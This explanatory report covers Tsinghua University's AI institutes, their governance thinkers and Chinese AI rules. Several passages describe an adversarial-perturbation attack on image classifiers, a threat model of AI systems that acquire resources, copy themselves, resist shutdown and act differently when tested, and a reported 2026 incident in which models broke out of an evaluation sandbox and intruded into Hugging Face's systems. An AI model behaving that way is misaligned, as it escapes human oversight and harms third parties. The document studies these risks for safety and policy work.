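# AI governance at Tsinghua University: the Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the Institute for AI International Governance

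## The two institutes and what connects them

Tsinghua University, in Beijing, is one of China's leading universities for science and engineering. It is also one of the country's main centers of research on AI governance, meaning the laws, technical standards, institutions and international agreements that governments and companies use to try to steer AI. Two of its institutes have similar names. The Institute for Artificial Intelligence (THUAI) opened in June 2018 and does technical research. The Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), which the university approved in April 2020, works on policy.

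Foreign interest in the two institutes extends beyond their research. Xue Lan, the head of I-AIIG, advises the Chinese government, and several Tsinghua scientists take part in international meetings on the risks of advanced AI. Observers disagree about how much the advice influences China's rules, and about whether the meetings improve safety or mostly represent China abroad. The answers depend partly on how the two institutes are connected. If THUAI develops a way to make AI systems safer, the method might reach regulators through I-AIIG, but only if people or projects link the two. There is less evidence than their names suggest that the institutes form a single enterprise with an engineering side and a policy side.

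### The technical institute

Tsinghua announced THUAI on 28 June 2018, at a two-day AI symposium held with Google. According to Synced's *Tsinghua University Launches Institute For AI; Hires Google’s Jeff Dean As Advisor*, Zhang Bo, a computer scientist and member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, became dean, and Andrew Chi-Chih Yao became director of the academic committee. Yao holds the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and his name appears across Tsinghua's AI bodies. Two weeks later, Boynton (2018) also reported, in *Tsinghua Uni Founds AI Research Institute Lead by CAS Academician*, that Zhang was dean and Yao had a committee role.

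The institute's stated focus was basic theory. Qiu Yong, then president of the university, argued at the launch that AI still lacked a theoretical framework and that universities were unusually well placed to build one. THUAI was also meant to bring disciplines together and help move AI into industry, and Synced listed Google, Tencent, Sogou and a robotics company as partners for work on algorithms and hardware. Boynton reports that Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, supported the institute itself through a committee role, while Synced reports that he was on the university's Advisory Committee on Computer Science. Synced is probably more reliable on this because it covered the symposium on the day.

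Neither report lists safety or governance among the institute's aims. THUAI's reputation in those areas comes from Zhang Bo's own programme, "third-generation AI", which combines symbolic reasoning with neural networks to make AI safe, trustworthy, reliable and extensible.

Since then, much of THUAI's institutional work has been setting up research centres. In September 2019 it began coordinating a Big Data Intelligence Research Center. According to Xinhua's *Tsinghua University Unveils Research Center on Big Data Intelligence* (2019), the centre would draw on data science, cognitive science and social science to develop "people-oriented" computing. A Foundation Model Research Center followed during the presidency of Wang Xiqin, who took over from Qiu in 2022. (Foundation models, such as those behind chatbots, are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks.) Tang Jie,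 a professor of computer science, became the centre's director, with Huang Minlie and Liu Zhiyuan from the same department as his deputies.

THUAI's leadership had changed by the time of that launch. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua Launches Foundation Model Research Center* lists Zhang Bo as honorary dean and Zhang Yaoxue, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, as director. English-language notices seem to use "dean" and "director" interchangeably for the top post. Sun Maosong, the executive vice director, became chief scientist at the new centre. He was still the institute's executive vice dean in June 2026, when Science and Technology Daily's *你越深刻，就越有可能跑赢AI* (2026) reported a talk in which he said language models have abilities that only humans used to have.

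Wang's speech at the launch gives some idea of what the university wanted from THUAI. He asked the new centre to coordinate development with security, integrate science with the humanities, and contribute to China's independent control of key technologies. He also asked for Party leadership and for cooperation between government, universities and companies. Safety was one item in a programme for building national capability. Speakers came from the computer science department, a Think Tank Research Center, Qinghai province's industry department and the AI company Zhipu. I-AIIG does not appear in the notice, though it would have been an obvious guest if the university thought of the two institutes as a pair.

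### The policy institute

I-AIIG is a "university-level" institution, which in Chinese academic administration means that it answers to the university itself rather than to a single school. Yang Bin, deputy head of Tsinghua's University Council, chairs its management committee, according to *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* (谢, 2026), a Xinhua dispatch from Hong Kong. The dean, Xue Lan, and two vice deans serve under the committee. I-AIIG names Liang Zheng as one of the vice deans, and its leadership page shows that a vice dean is also deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), Tsinghua's institute for security policy.

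Xue is a scholar of science and technology policy. He was in the leadership of Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management from 2000 to 2018, finally as its dean. Caixin's speaker profile for a 2024 conference lists him as dean of Schwarzman College, a graduate college at Tsinghua, and as head or co-head of three research institutes, including I-AIIG. It also lists him as a counsellor of the State Council, China's cabinet. He therefore has a formal advisory position in government that is separate from his role running I-AIIG.

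I-AIIG is fairly open about its aim of serving China's part in international AI politics. Its overview says it researches the main theoretical issues and policy needs of global AI governance both to raise Tsinghua's academic influence and policy leadership and to provide "intellectual support for China's active engagement ...". Independent scholarship can coexist with such an aim, and many Western think tanks have a similar one, but it affects how much weight an outsider should give to the institute's account of its own meetings.

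I-AIIG's research is social science, and its home page lists three examples. One paper finds that people contact the government less when software answers their enquiries, and that the drop is larger when the software learns from data than when it follows fixed rules. Another examines what the public expects of AI in different technological settings. The third examines why some countries' governments have adopted AI more than others, and treats adoption as a matter of degree. This work is useful to a ministry, but none of it is research on how to make a powerful model safe, so if I-AIIG wants to advise on that, it has to get the technical content from somebody else.

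Much of the remaining activity involves bringing people together. I-AIIG hosts the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum, which was held in Hong Kong in December 2026 with two other universities as co-organisers. It also runs lectures, newsletters and a youth bootcamp, and houses a United Nations University hub on ethical AI, announced in April 2026 (*United Nations University and Tsinghua University launch the UNU Hub*, 2026).

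### Shared people and joint work

Zhang Bo and Yao are the documented link between the two institutes. Zhang, THUAI's founding dean, sits on I-AIIG's academic committee. Yao chairs that committee and became chair of THUAI's equivalent committee in 2018. I-AIIG's *Academic Committee* page lists them alongside Dai Qionghai, Gong Ke, Gao Wen, Ya-Qin Zhang, Guo Yike and the British computer scientist Stuart Russell, among others.

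It is unclear how much these connections matter. Academic committees at Chinese university institutes typically review research plans and lend the institute prestige, and their members need not do any research there. Zhang's seat gives him a way to reach Xue Lan, but it does not show that he uses it, or that anyone at THUAI has ever written a policy brief with anyone at I-AIIG. Yao's double role is even weaker evidence, because the source for his position at THUAI dates from the institute's first weeks, and he has since taken charge of a newer and larger AI school at the same university.

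*Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (IIIS, Tsinghua University) credits Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Russell and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with starting the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), the meetings since 2023 at which Chinese and Western scientists sign joint statements on AI risk. All but Bengio are on I-AIIG's academic committee. On paper, the committee ties I-AIIG to the IDAIS founders at least as closely as to THUAI.

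I-AIIG has some joint work on record with technical institutions. On 11 February 2025, during the AI Action Summit in Paris, it organised a side event on AI technology and its applications with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao also heads. Guangming Online's *“人工智能技术及其应用进展”专题边会在巴黎举行* (2026) names the two as organisers on behalf of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese institutions that serves as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes.

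The second case is closer to real technical exchange. On 18 July 2026, during the World AI Conference in Shanghai, CnAISDA held a closed-door evening meeting on critical infrastructure and the safety of frontier AI (the most capable current models). I-AIIG co-hosted it with CISS, with a research academy from outside the university, and with Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences (IIIS), a computer science institute under Yao. According to I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), Yao opened with the latest work of "the Tsinghua team" on safety benchmarks and automated evaluation of frontier models. Xu Wei, the deputy director of IIIS, then spoke on safety benchmarking, and Xue Lan spoke on how to assess countries' AI capability. More than 70 people attended, including conference delegates from Britain, the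 United States, India and elsewhere.

At this event, engineers who build safety tests and a scholar who advises the State Council appeared on the same programme. But the engineers came from IIIS, THUAI was not among the hosts, and the account gives no THUAI affiliation for any speaker. Two events are a small sample, but in both, I-AIIG's technical partner was an institution that Yao runs.

I-AIIG's overview page names close partners, including the Technical University of Munich, Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon and the United Nations Development Programme, but not THUAI. This may be because the two institutes share a campus. However, THUAI is also missing from the home page's list of links, which includes other Tsinghua bodies: CISS, the Institute for AI Industry Research, and the China Institute of Science and Technology Policy, which is another of Xue's institutes. The list also omits IIIS, with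 which I-AIIG demonstrably works, so THUAI's absence is weak evidence that the two institutes do not cooperate. The pages show only that I-AIIG advertises no agreement, joint project or ethics centre with THUAI, and the connection on record is through individual people.

### The rest of the campus

Tsinghua has other bodies that deal with AI besides THUAI and I-AIIG, and they cover much of the work that falls between the two institutes' areas.

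CISS, whose founding chair is the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, covers AI as a matter of war and peace. At a symposium it held in October 2025, more than thirty experts from nine countries discussed AI in armed conflict and ways for states to build confidence in each other (CISS, 2025). Since 2019 CISS has also held talks on AI and international security with the Brookings Institution in Washington. The Institute for AI Industry Research, which Tsinghua set up in December 2020, focuses on companies. Xinhua's *Tsinghua University establishes institute for AI industry research* (2020) gave its purpose as using AI to upgrade industry and promote social progress, with companies helping to train its researchers. IIIS does computer science and, as the Shanghai meeting showed, safety evaluation.

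The newest of the large bodies is the College of AI, which Tsinghua founded in April 2024 with Yao as its head. The College divides its work into "AI core", which covers theory, algorithms and computing architecture, and "AI+", which covers the use of AI in other fields. It places "AI security governance" under "AI+", beside medicine and intelligent vehicles, and separately lists AI safety theory among the areas where it plans to deepen its research. The boundaries between the College and other bodies are loose, so a project on testing large models for dangerous behaviour could sit in the College, in IIIS or in THUAI's Foundation Model Research Center.

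The technical safety work that Tsinghua publicises has tended to come from Yao's side of the university. In the summer of 2025 its College of AI announced a paper on the safety of large models that ICML, a major machine learning conference, had selected for an oral presentation. In March 2026 the College held a seminar with the Safe AI Forum, which convenes the IDAIS meetings. The benchmarks that Yao and Xu Wei presented in Shanghai are also part of this work.

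A count of news items by institute may understate THUAI's safety research, because its members' work could easily appear under the computer science department's name. The three professors who run THUAI's foundation model centre all belong to that department, which also announced the centre's launch. THUAI gave Tsinghua its early programme for safe AI, but it is no longer the only part of the university doing such research and does not appear to be the most visible one.

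In July 2026 Tsinghua launched another body, the Qingzhi AI safety hub (清智人工智能安全枢纽), at a ceremony that was also an international academic symposium on AI safety, according to a headline in the university's news list for 21 July. Unlike THUAI, founded in 2018, and the College of AI, founded in 2024, the hub has safety in its name. Neither of the two institutes appears in the headline, nor does any department, so it is unclear from the headline who runs the hub. That will determine whether the hub extends Yao's group of institutions, draws THUAI back in or gives I-AIIG a technical partner of its own.

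## Three views at Tsinghua of what AI governance requires

The main figures at these institutes differ on what is wrong with AI. Zhang Bo, THUAI's founding dean, thinks present systems are unsafe because the science behind them is incomplete. Xue Lan, at I-AIIG, thinks institutions, rules and public trust determine how a technology affects society. Andrew Yao and Fu Ying worry about disasters that no country could prevent alone, so they put cooperation between rival states first. These views are compatible enough that Xue and Yao have signed the same paper on extreme risks, but they lead to different advice about what to fund and whom to regulate.

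### Zhang Bo: a fault in the science

In May 2019 THUAI opened a Center for Fundamental Theories. According to Xinhua's *Chinese university aims to bring trust, resilience to next-generation AI* (2019), Zhang argued at the opening that AI in safety-critical settings must become comprehensible and more robust. Zhang, Zhu Jun and Su Hang made the full argument a year later in *Toward the third generation of artificial intelligence* (2020), which divides the history of AI into generations.

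The first generation used knowledge that people wrote down as symbols and rules. IBM's chess program Deep Blue drew on 700,000 games by masters. People can follow the reasoning of such a program, because each symbol has a meaning and simple symbols combine into complex ones. But people have to supply the knowledge by hand, and the methods work only on orderly problems in which all the information is available. The second generation, neural networks, learns from data. On ImageNet, a standard collection of 14 million labelled pictures, the error rate fell from about 50% in 2011 to 3.57% in 2015, below the human rate of 5.1%.

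Zhang and his colleagues trace the success and the fragility of neural networks to the same theory. Suppose a network has to learn the true relation between inputs x, such as photographs, and outputs y, such as labels. Training searches through candidate functions f_θ, one for each setting θ of the network's parameters, for the one with the lowest average error:

f* = arg min E[ℓ(f_θ(x), y)]

Here ℓ measures the error on a single example. As examples accumulate, f* is mathematically guaranteed to approach the true relation only if the engineers choose the network and the error measure independently of the data, the number of examples is enormous, and the examples are complete and free of noise. Real data never meet the last condition, so a network can do very well on material like its training data and still be badly wrong about whatever the data left out.

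The paper gives a second cause, which also explains why networks are opaque. A network learns fragments that recur in its training pictures, and these need not match anything a person would call a part of the object. The paper describes a unit in one image classifier that responded most strongly to a small feature of a bird's head. The unit responded just as strongly to altered pictures of people, beer bottles and horses that contained a similar fragment, and the classifier labelled them all as birds.

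Their example of a deliberate attack starts with a photograph of the Alps, which a classifier called Inception v3 labelled correctly with 94.39% confidence. The attacker works out, for every pixel, which direction of change would push the classifier further from the right answer, and then moves each pixel a tiny step that way:

x ← x + α · sign(g)

In this formula x is the picture, α is the step size, and g is a running total of the error's slope at each pixel, with earlier rounds counting for less. The running total keeps a misleading slope in any single round from diverting the attack. After ten rounds the picture looked unchanged to a human, but Inception v3 identified it as a dog with 99.99% confidence. This was higher than its confidence in the correct label had been, so the confidence score would not have alerted an operator to the error.

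The proposed remedy is to build knowledge back into AI systems. One approach, modelled loosely on the brain, keeps perception and concepts in separate layers and uses knowledge to connect them. The system would learn that a dog has legs, a head and a tail, and would recognise one by finding those parts together. Adding invisible noise to a picture of a mountain should then no longer make the system see a dog, because the noise contains no legs. The research had only partly achieved this. One of its networks developed units that responded to the outlines of whole faces, cars, elephants and birds, but it could not break these down into parts and sub-parts.

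The other route keeps the neural network and repairs it from within. In one experiment the team trained a network on pictures with accompanying text, and added a second term to the usual error:

L = −log p(y | x, h) + λ · L_I(φ(x), s)

The first term penalises wrong answers. The second penalises internal features φ(x) that differ from s, a set of human-readable topics drawn from the text, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The team also built a filter that removes adversarial noise, which won the defence event at a 2017 competition. They write that new attacks soon broke many of the published defences, partly because a network fits functions without understanding the problem. They were unsure how far either approach would go, so they recommended pursuing both.

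The paper is about engineering, but it bears on regulation in a way that I-AIIG's kind of research cannot. An inspector can certify a bridge because engineers know what load will break it. If nobody can predict which inputs will make a neural network fail, certifying one means much less, however good the law is.

The claim that neither approach can get far on its own looks weaker than it did in 2020. The paper reported that systems answering multiple-choice questions about a picture and a passage did only slightly better than guessing. Large models now answer such questions routinely, after training on far more data and without a separate layer of symbols. The claim about safety has held up better. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), the warning that Yao and Xue signed, lists robustness and interpretability among the unsolved problems and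 notes that some aspects of robustness fail to improve, or even get worse, as models grow.

There is little direct evidence for the cure. In *中国工程院院士邓中翰：将CPU所承载的规则约束嵌入大模型底层，可减少AI幻觉*, 张 (2026) interviewed Deng Zhonghan, a chip developer outside Tsinghua who holds a similar view. Deng said that building human rules and constraints into the computation beneath a language model reduces its false statements. He gave no figures, and his team develops the chips that would do this. A convincing test would compare two systems of equal ability, one with built-in knowledge and one without, by having attackers who know both designs try to break them.

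Zhang himself has more recently discussed three kinds of "subject" that AI might become. He did so on 10 January 2026, when he closed AGI-Next, a Beijing summit that Tsinghua hosted with the AI company Zhipu. In the abridged translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), he says that AI can already act, which he welcomes. He says it cannot yet bear responsibility, and he thinks giving it that ability is desirable but technically very hard. He says people most fear that AI will become conscious, but he told company leaders that they need not think that far ahead.

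He also questioned whether machines should align with humans at all, since humans are greedy and deceptive and machines originally were not. That claim about machines is doubtful for language models, because they learn from what humans have written. Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at Renmin University, made that point in a report by China News Service (2026), *人工智能安全风险凸显 业内专家共议“让AI做成好事”*. His team has catalogued 176 patterns of bad human behaviour and found fewer than 30 of them in large models so far, which he takes as a sign that many risks have yet to surface.

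Zhang concluded that governing people, meaning researchers and users, matters most. This is quite different from the paper that located the danger in learning theory. He may have changed his mind, or he may have been speaking to an audience of entrepreneurs about their duties. Either way, his most recent published position on governance is closer to Xue Lan's than his best-known work would suggest.

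### Xue Lan: institutions that keep pace

Xue argues against technological determinism, the belief that better models will bring social benefits by themselves. In a speech translated in Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (2026), he uses the car as a counterexample. For its first decade or two, the car was a toy for the rich. It changed society only after Ford cut the price of a Model T from $850 to $300 and governments and businesses supplied roads, petrol stations, loans, insurance, driving licences and traffic lights. Xue compares today's language models to early car engines and argues that AI lacks the equivalent of the road system and the traffic code.

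By that he means rules on who owns data and who pays when a system fails, as well as auditing, certification and supervised trials. Such rules would turn fairness or transparency into measurable, enforceable requirements. He also counts public trust as infrastructure, and thinks China has an advantage there because its public is unusually positive about AI.

His evidence is about capable technologies that were not widely adopted. Reports that AI could read medical images better than doctors appeared years ago, but hospitals still had to decide who would be responsible for a death. Officials in California told him that self-driving lorries were technically ready for long motorway routes and would probably reduce accidents caused by tired drivers, but they expected slow adoption because the drivers' unions were opposed. These cases support the claim that institutions decide whether a technology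 spreads more strongly than the claim that institutions make it safe. If the officials were right about the lorries, social resistance was delaying a safety improvement.

The car comparison is also weak because traffic law had decades to catch up with traffic, and Xue seems aware that AI law may not. Pekingnology (2026) also translated his interview with the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, in which he says AI can arrive "like a tsunami" and past experience will not be enough for new problems. Lawmaking tends to lag because it has to be careful, yet in the same interview he praises China for bringing in laws quickly whenever a problem appears. Quick reaction helps with fake videos, because the first cases do limited harm. It helps much less with loss of control, the risk he calls the most concerning, because the first case might already do severe harm. He wants humans to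 keep ultimate control over AI and never hand value judgements to machines, and he says the world must avoid a stage at which models improve themselves without engineers. Asked whether a pause in development could work, he described that danger but did not say yes or no.

By October 2026 Xue was applying the institutional argument globally. His *人工智能全球治理的现状与机遇* (2026) ("The current state and opportunities of global AI governance") identifies four structural problems. The United Nations has legitimacy but cannot act quickly, while the AI summits set agendas that bind nobody. The leading powers treat governance as part of their technological competition. Poorer countries lack computing power, data and a voice. Safety principles have too little technical support, because each country tests models in its own way and no one can check one country's results against another's.

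Much of the essay presents Chinese policy as the answer to these problems and accuses technologically leading states of presenting a blockade as governance. Its practical proposals are useful even to readers who discount that argument. Xue wants countries to recognise each other's safety tests, starting within the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in Shanghai in July 2026 with 29 founding members. He expected the first talks between China and the United States to prioritise a system for notifying each other of risks from frontier models. He chose both measures because they are technical and less politically sensitive than most alternatives. He also asks a question that diplomats often skip, which is how a test approved by a standards body, or a bargain between two great powers, becomes a rule for everyone else.

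Xue's broader thesis would be easier to judge if researchers compared harm from the same models in places with different rules on liability and auditing. His point about testing would take much less work to check, since two national institutes could examine the same model separately and publish their findings. Disagreement about whether the model was dangerous would support Xue's case for common standards, while agreement would make mutual recognition easy.

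### Andrew Yao and Fu Ying: cooperation between rivals

Yao co-wrote the paper by Bengio and colleagues, a detailed warning whose final version appeared in *Science* in May 2024. Its 25 authors include Xue, Geoffrey Hinton and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. The paper focuses on systems that pursue goals on their own. Training rewards rarely capture exactly what the designers want, and training data never cover every situation, so a system may end up with goals that nobody intended. A capable one could then gain people's trust, acquire money, copy itself across servers and resist attempts to stop it. People could also lose control in a more ordinary way, if companies and armies hand decisions to AI because checking them would slow them down relative to competitors. The worst outcomes the paper describes are large-scale loss of life and the marginalisation or extinction of humanity.

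Xue and his co-authors propose tougher measures than any in his solo writing. They ask large companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They want developers to make a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that a system will stay within acceptable risk, as makers of aircraft and medical devices do. They say governments should be ready to license the most capable systems, restrict their autonomy and halt their development. Strict rules would come into force automatically when AI reached set capabilities. This would address Xue's worry about slow legislation, because lawmakers would pass the rules beforehand.

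Competition makes this an international problem, because a developer or country that stops for safety may lose to one that does not. Fu Ying describes the problem in terms of states. At a Paris event in February 2025, according to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), she recalled telling Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt in 2019 that if countries used advanced AI against each other, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand". She treats geopolitical interference as a safety concern in its own right, alongside the risks of everyday applications and of the technology itself. In Fu (2025), *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, she complains that some countries are trying to close platforms for cooperation just when everyone needs them. She has American restrictions in mind, and says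 little about what China might give up.

Yao's version is more technical. According to I-AIIG, he named three categories of risk at the closed-door meeting in Shanghai in July 2026: misuse, "long-horizon loss of control" and "cognitive erosion". I-AIIG's summary does not define them, but "long-horizon loss of control" presumably means that systems slip out of human direction over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion" that people's own thinking declines as they rely on machines. He argued that safety cannot come from isolation and needs open methods, shared standards and evaluations that others can reproduce. This is a modest kind of cooperation, since rivals can check each other's results without having to trust each other.

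The case depends on both sides fearing the same things, and some evidence suggests they do. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes American experts and politicians on both misuse and loss of control, including four senators who warned that advanced AI could help someone develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. In April 2026 Yao joined Western scientists in London to discuss the shared threat of AI-enabled attacks, according to 清华大学智能产业研究院's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). But scientists' shared fears do not commit a government, and by September President Trump had repeatedly called slowing AI a hoax, according to Yicai's *专访张宏江* (2026).

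The difficulty of verification is a harder objection. In that interview Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, supports international oversight but explains why nuclear arms control is a poor guide. States carry out most nuclear tests, which leave traces that satellites and seismometers can detect, whereas AI is software made by many competing companies. A state that cannot check whether its rival is keeping a promise has reason to break its own. Reproducible evaluation helps only with models that a country chooses to submit. The test of Yao and Fu's view would be whether one government reported a dangerous failure to the other before it had to, and whether the other changed what it did in response.

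### Built in or imposed

Zhang's 2020 paper implies that safety has to come from the model's design, while Xue's speech implies that much of it comes from outside the model. Bengio and colleagues, in a paper that Xue and Yao also signed, give a reason one might want both. They call for research breakthroughs but admit that they do not know whether technical work can solve the problems in time. If it cannot, they write, preventing developers from cutting corners will take extreme governance measures. By that reasoning, outside controls matter most if Zhang's programme fails or succeeds too late.

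Regulation also depends on research. Xue wants enforceable transparency requirements, and someone has to discover what a regulator should measure. Tests alone will not be enough, because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, an evaluation can reveal a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out, and an advanced system might behave differently when tested.

An incident in July 2026 bears on both positions. China News Service reported that OpenAI had acknowledged that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model broke out of an isolated environment during an internal evaluation and intruded into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Both the outside control, isolation, and whatever restraint the developers had trained into the models failed. Zhang Hongjiang found the incident alarming because nobody had designed the model to do harm. Zeng Yi's conclusion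 that inner design and external rules have to work together seems right, though it leaves open how much to rely on each. If researchers could predict the conditions under which a model will fail, and those predictions held up under hostile testing, the balance would be clearer and a regulator could certify the model itself. Until then, limiting what a model may access, with wide safety margins, is the safer choice.

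### Which risks come first

Xue's list of risks in the *People's Daily* is close to Yao's, and both include misuse and loss of control. Xue's remaining category is systemic risk, the effect of AI on different parts of society. Yao's is cognitive erosion, which Xue also raises when he talks about people handing their thinking to machines. Fu begins with applications already in use in finance, health care and city management. Zhang told company leaders to leave machine consciousness for later.

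Xue and the *Science* paper differ in emphasis more than their lists suggest. Xue ranks loss of control as the most concerning risk, but his speech is overwhelmingly about getting society to adopt AI well. A government that followed the speech would work on liability law, data markets and AI literacy, while one that followed the *Science* paper would build an agency able to inspect the few most powerful models and stop them. Bengio and colleagues argue that no one has to choose between addressing present and future harms, since the two often share mechanisms. That is plausible for research, but skilled inspectors and legislative time are scarcer, so governments may still have to choose. Mandatory incident reporting, which the paper also proposes, would at least show which harms are growing fastest. It could not rank a catastrophe that has not happened yet, so governments would have to judge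 how bad and how likely one is.

### Whether open release helps

Fu and Yoshua Bengio disagreed about open AI models on a panel in Paris. Chinese companies often release their models with open weights, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters, run the model and modify it. According to the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*, Fu argued that openness gives people "better opportunities to detect and solve problems" and that the secrecy of the technology giants makes people nervous. Bengio replied that openness also makes the technology available to criminals, but conceded that problems were easier to spot in the Chinese model DeepSeek than in ChatGPT.

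Both have a point, and Zhang Bo's work affects how much weight each deserves. People can find flaws in ordinary source code by reading it, because programmers write it to be read. A neural network's parameters are billions of numbers, and if Zhang Bo is right about opacity, people can learn rather little from reading them. Outsiders can still probe, retrain and attack the model in ways that a closed service prevents, so the benefit Fu describes is real but comes more from experiment than from inspection. However, a criminal could also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Zhang Hongjiang says open-weight models carry a higher risk of misuse than closed ones because they are easy to fine-tune, so Chinese experts do not all agree with Fu.

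Bengio and colleagues propose a way to get some of the benefit of open release at lower risk. Developers would have to give outside auditors full access to a model's internals from the start of its development, including the right to retrain it, without having to give the public the same access. This would not help countries that want capable models of their own, and helping them is Xue's main reason for supporting open release. He proposes large training programmes built on China's popular open models, so that poorer countries can adapt AI to their own languages and needs.

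This is hard to reconcile with the paper he signed in 2024, which calls for governments to be able to control access to exceptionally capable systems and halt their deployment, because nobody can recall a model from the thousands of computers that have downloaded it. The two positions are compatible if countries release models freely below some level of dangerous capability and restrict them above it, but Xue sets no such level in his essay. Choosing one would require evidence on how much more harm an attacker can do with an open model than with a closed one, and how often outsiders who find a flaw in an open model get the fix into copies already in use.

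## Whether the advice shapes Chinese AI rules

Xue Lan wants liability rules, audits and safety tests that other countries would accept, and he has better access than most academics to the officials who could impose them. It is harder to tell whether that access has changed any rule. Chinese ministries seldom publish the advice they receive, so much of the evidence is similar wording in documents written years apart.

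### How a professor advises the state

Xue, a State Council counsellor, also chairs the national expert committee on AI governance, which advises the Ministry of Science and Technology. Schwarzman College's *Lan Xue* lists the chairmanship, and he still held it in July 2026, according to Fudan University's *Xue Lan* (2026). The appointment is personal, so the committee's work is not I-AIIG's.

Academics also advise regulators through consultation, which is less visible. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, reconstructed how China wrote its first two binding AI regulations, one on recommendation algorithms (2021) and one on AI-generated media (2022). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, led the work. The CAC has long controlled online content but has limited expertise in the technical and legal details of AI, so it may consult more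 than a hundred outsiders on a single regulation. Some offer general comments, others write commissioned reports, and others join a drafting group and write parts of the text. The draft then goes to the CAC's other bureaus, to other ministries, to the public and back to the ministries. At each round, an adviser can add an idea or a ministry can remove one.

The CAC does not always name its advisers. Sheehan found that the choice of advisers depends partly on which bureau is drafting and whom its head already knows. His history of the two regulations mentions neither Xue nor I-AIIG. Xue may have advised the CAC privately, but his committee serves a different ministry, and the CAC drove the first wave of binding rules.

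### The committee's principles and norms

The committee published eight governance principles on 17 June 2019. China Daily's *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists them as harmony with humans, fairness, inclusion, privacy, safety and controllability, shared responsibility, open collaboration and "agile governance". Under safety, the committee wanted AI systems to become more transparent, interpretable and robust. A month earlier at THUAI, Zhang Bo had called for comprehensible and robust AI, but these were common aims by then, so the overlap is not evidence that he influenced the text. Agile governance means adjusting the rules as problems appear, and Xue was still recommending it in a 2024 speech (Geopolitechs, 2024). The principles had no legal force. In *New principles in place for future AI growth*, Zhang Zhihao (2019) presented them as a framework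 for scientists and lawmakers.

The committee's Ethical Norms of September 2021 are more detailed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation, *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021). The norms contain six basic requirements and eighteen specific ones for anyone who manages, develops, supplies or uses AI. The fourth basic requirement, on controllability and trustworthiness, includes a clause on human control. Under this clause, people must be able to refuse an AI service, and to withdraw from an interaction or shut down a system at any time. It ends, "Ensure that AI is always under human control." CSET notes that the document specifies no means of enforcement or punishment, so a company could ignore the clause without penalty under the norms themselves.

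I-AIIG could not have shaped the 2019 principles, because the university did not approve it until 2020. It existed by September 2021, but the committee issued the norms in its own name. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) say that Xue chaired the committee, but they do not say he wrote the norms. They do call him the lead drafter of a 2024 report by several Chinese institutions on AI safety as a global public good.

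### Following one clause

Some of the committee's language on control came from the Party. Senior leaders had for years wanted AI to be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, Sheehan (2024) thinks they mainly meant national security and China's sovereign control of the technology. The preamble to the 2019 principles repeats the phrase almost exactly. The 2021 clause instead concerned human control of AI, and Sheehan calls it the first hint that worries about advanced AI were entering policy.

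In October 2023 Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, which included a call to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Sheehan thinks the phrase echoes the 2021 norms, and he argues that Xi's use of it turned one ministry's soft law into a principle endorsed by the leadership. The wording is close, and the committee's document was an obvious source for officials. But anyone worried about runaway AI would write much the same sentence, and by 2023 many people abroad were doing so. It is plausible, perhaps even likely, that the norms influenced the initiative, but nobody has shown that they did.

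The link to the Third Plenum is weaker. At this meeting in July 2024, Party leaders set out economic and social policy for the next five years and called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". That sentence does not mention human control. Chinese also uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so the wording alone does not show which the leaders meant. Sheehan infers that they had large public dangers in mind, because the sentence appears near food and drug safety, biosafety and disaster relief. An official explainer mentioned employment, privacy and international relations. A call for research on keeping large models controllable came only later, in a *People's Daily* article by a senior official from Jiangsu province. Warnings from scientists, including Yao and Xue, may have helped put AI on the plenum's list, but there is no specific evidence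 that the committee's clause did.

The clause took practical effect, in a changed form, through ethics review. A draft of new measures from August 2025 required a second review by experts for certain projects, including highly autonomous decision-making systems used where safety or health is at risk, according to Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown's CSET* (2026). On 3 April 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other agencies issued the trial version, translated in full in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026). Universities and companies must submit AI projects that may pose ethical risks to an ethics committee, which normally decides within 30 days and can later suspend or end the work. Among other things, the committee must check whether users can "control, guide, and intervene in the basic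 operation" of a system.

The 2021 norms and the 2026 measures share much more than one phrase. Five of the measures' six headings for review (human well-being, fairness, controllability and trustworthiness, accountability, and privacy) correspond to five of the six basic norms. The sixth heading is transparency, while the sixth norm is the cultivation of ethics. Both documents begin with the aim of promoting fairness, justice, harmony and safety, and both include the goal of building ethics into the whole process of making AI. This much overlap is unlikely to be chance, so the drafters probably worked from the committee's norms or from a text based on them.

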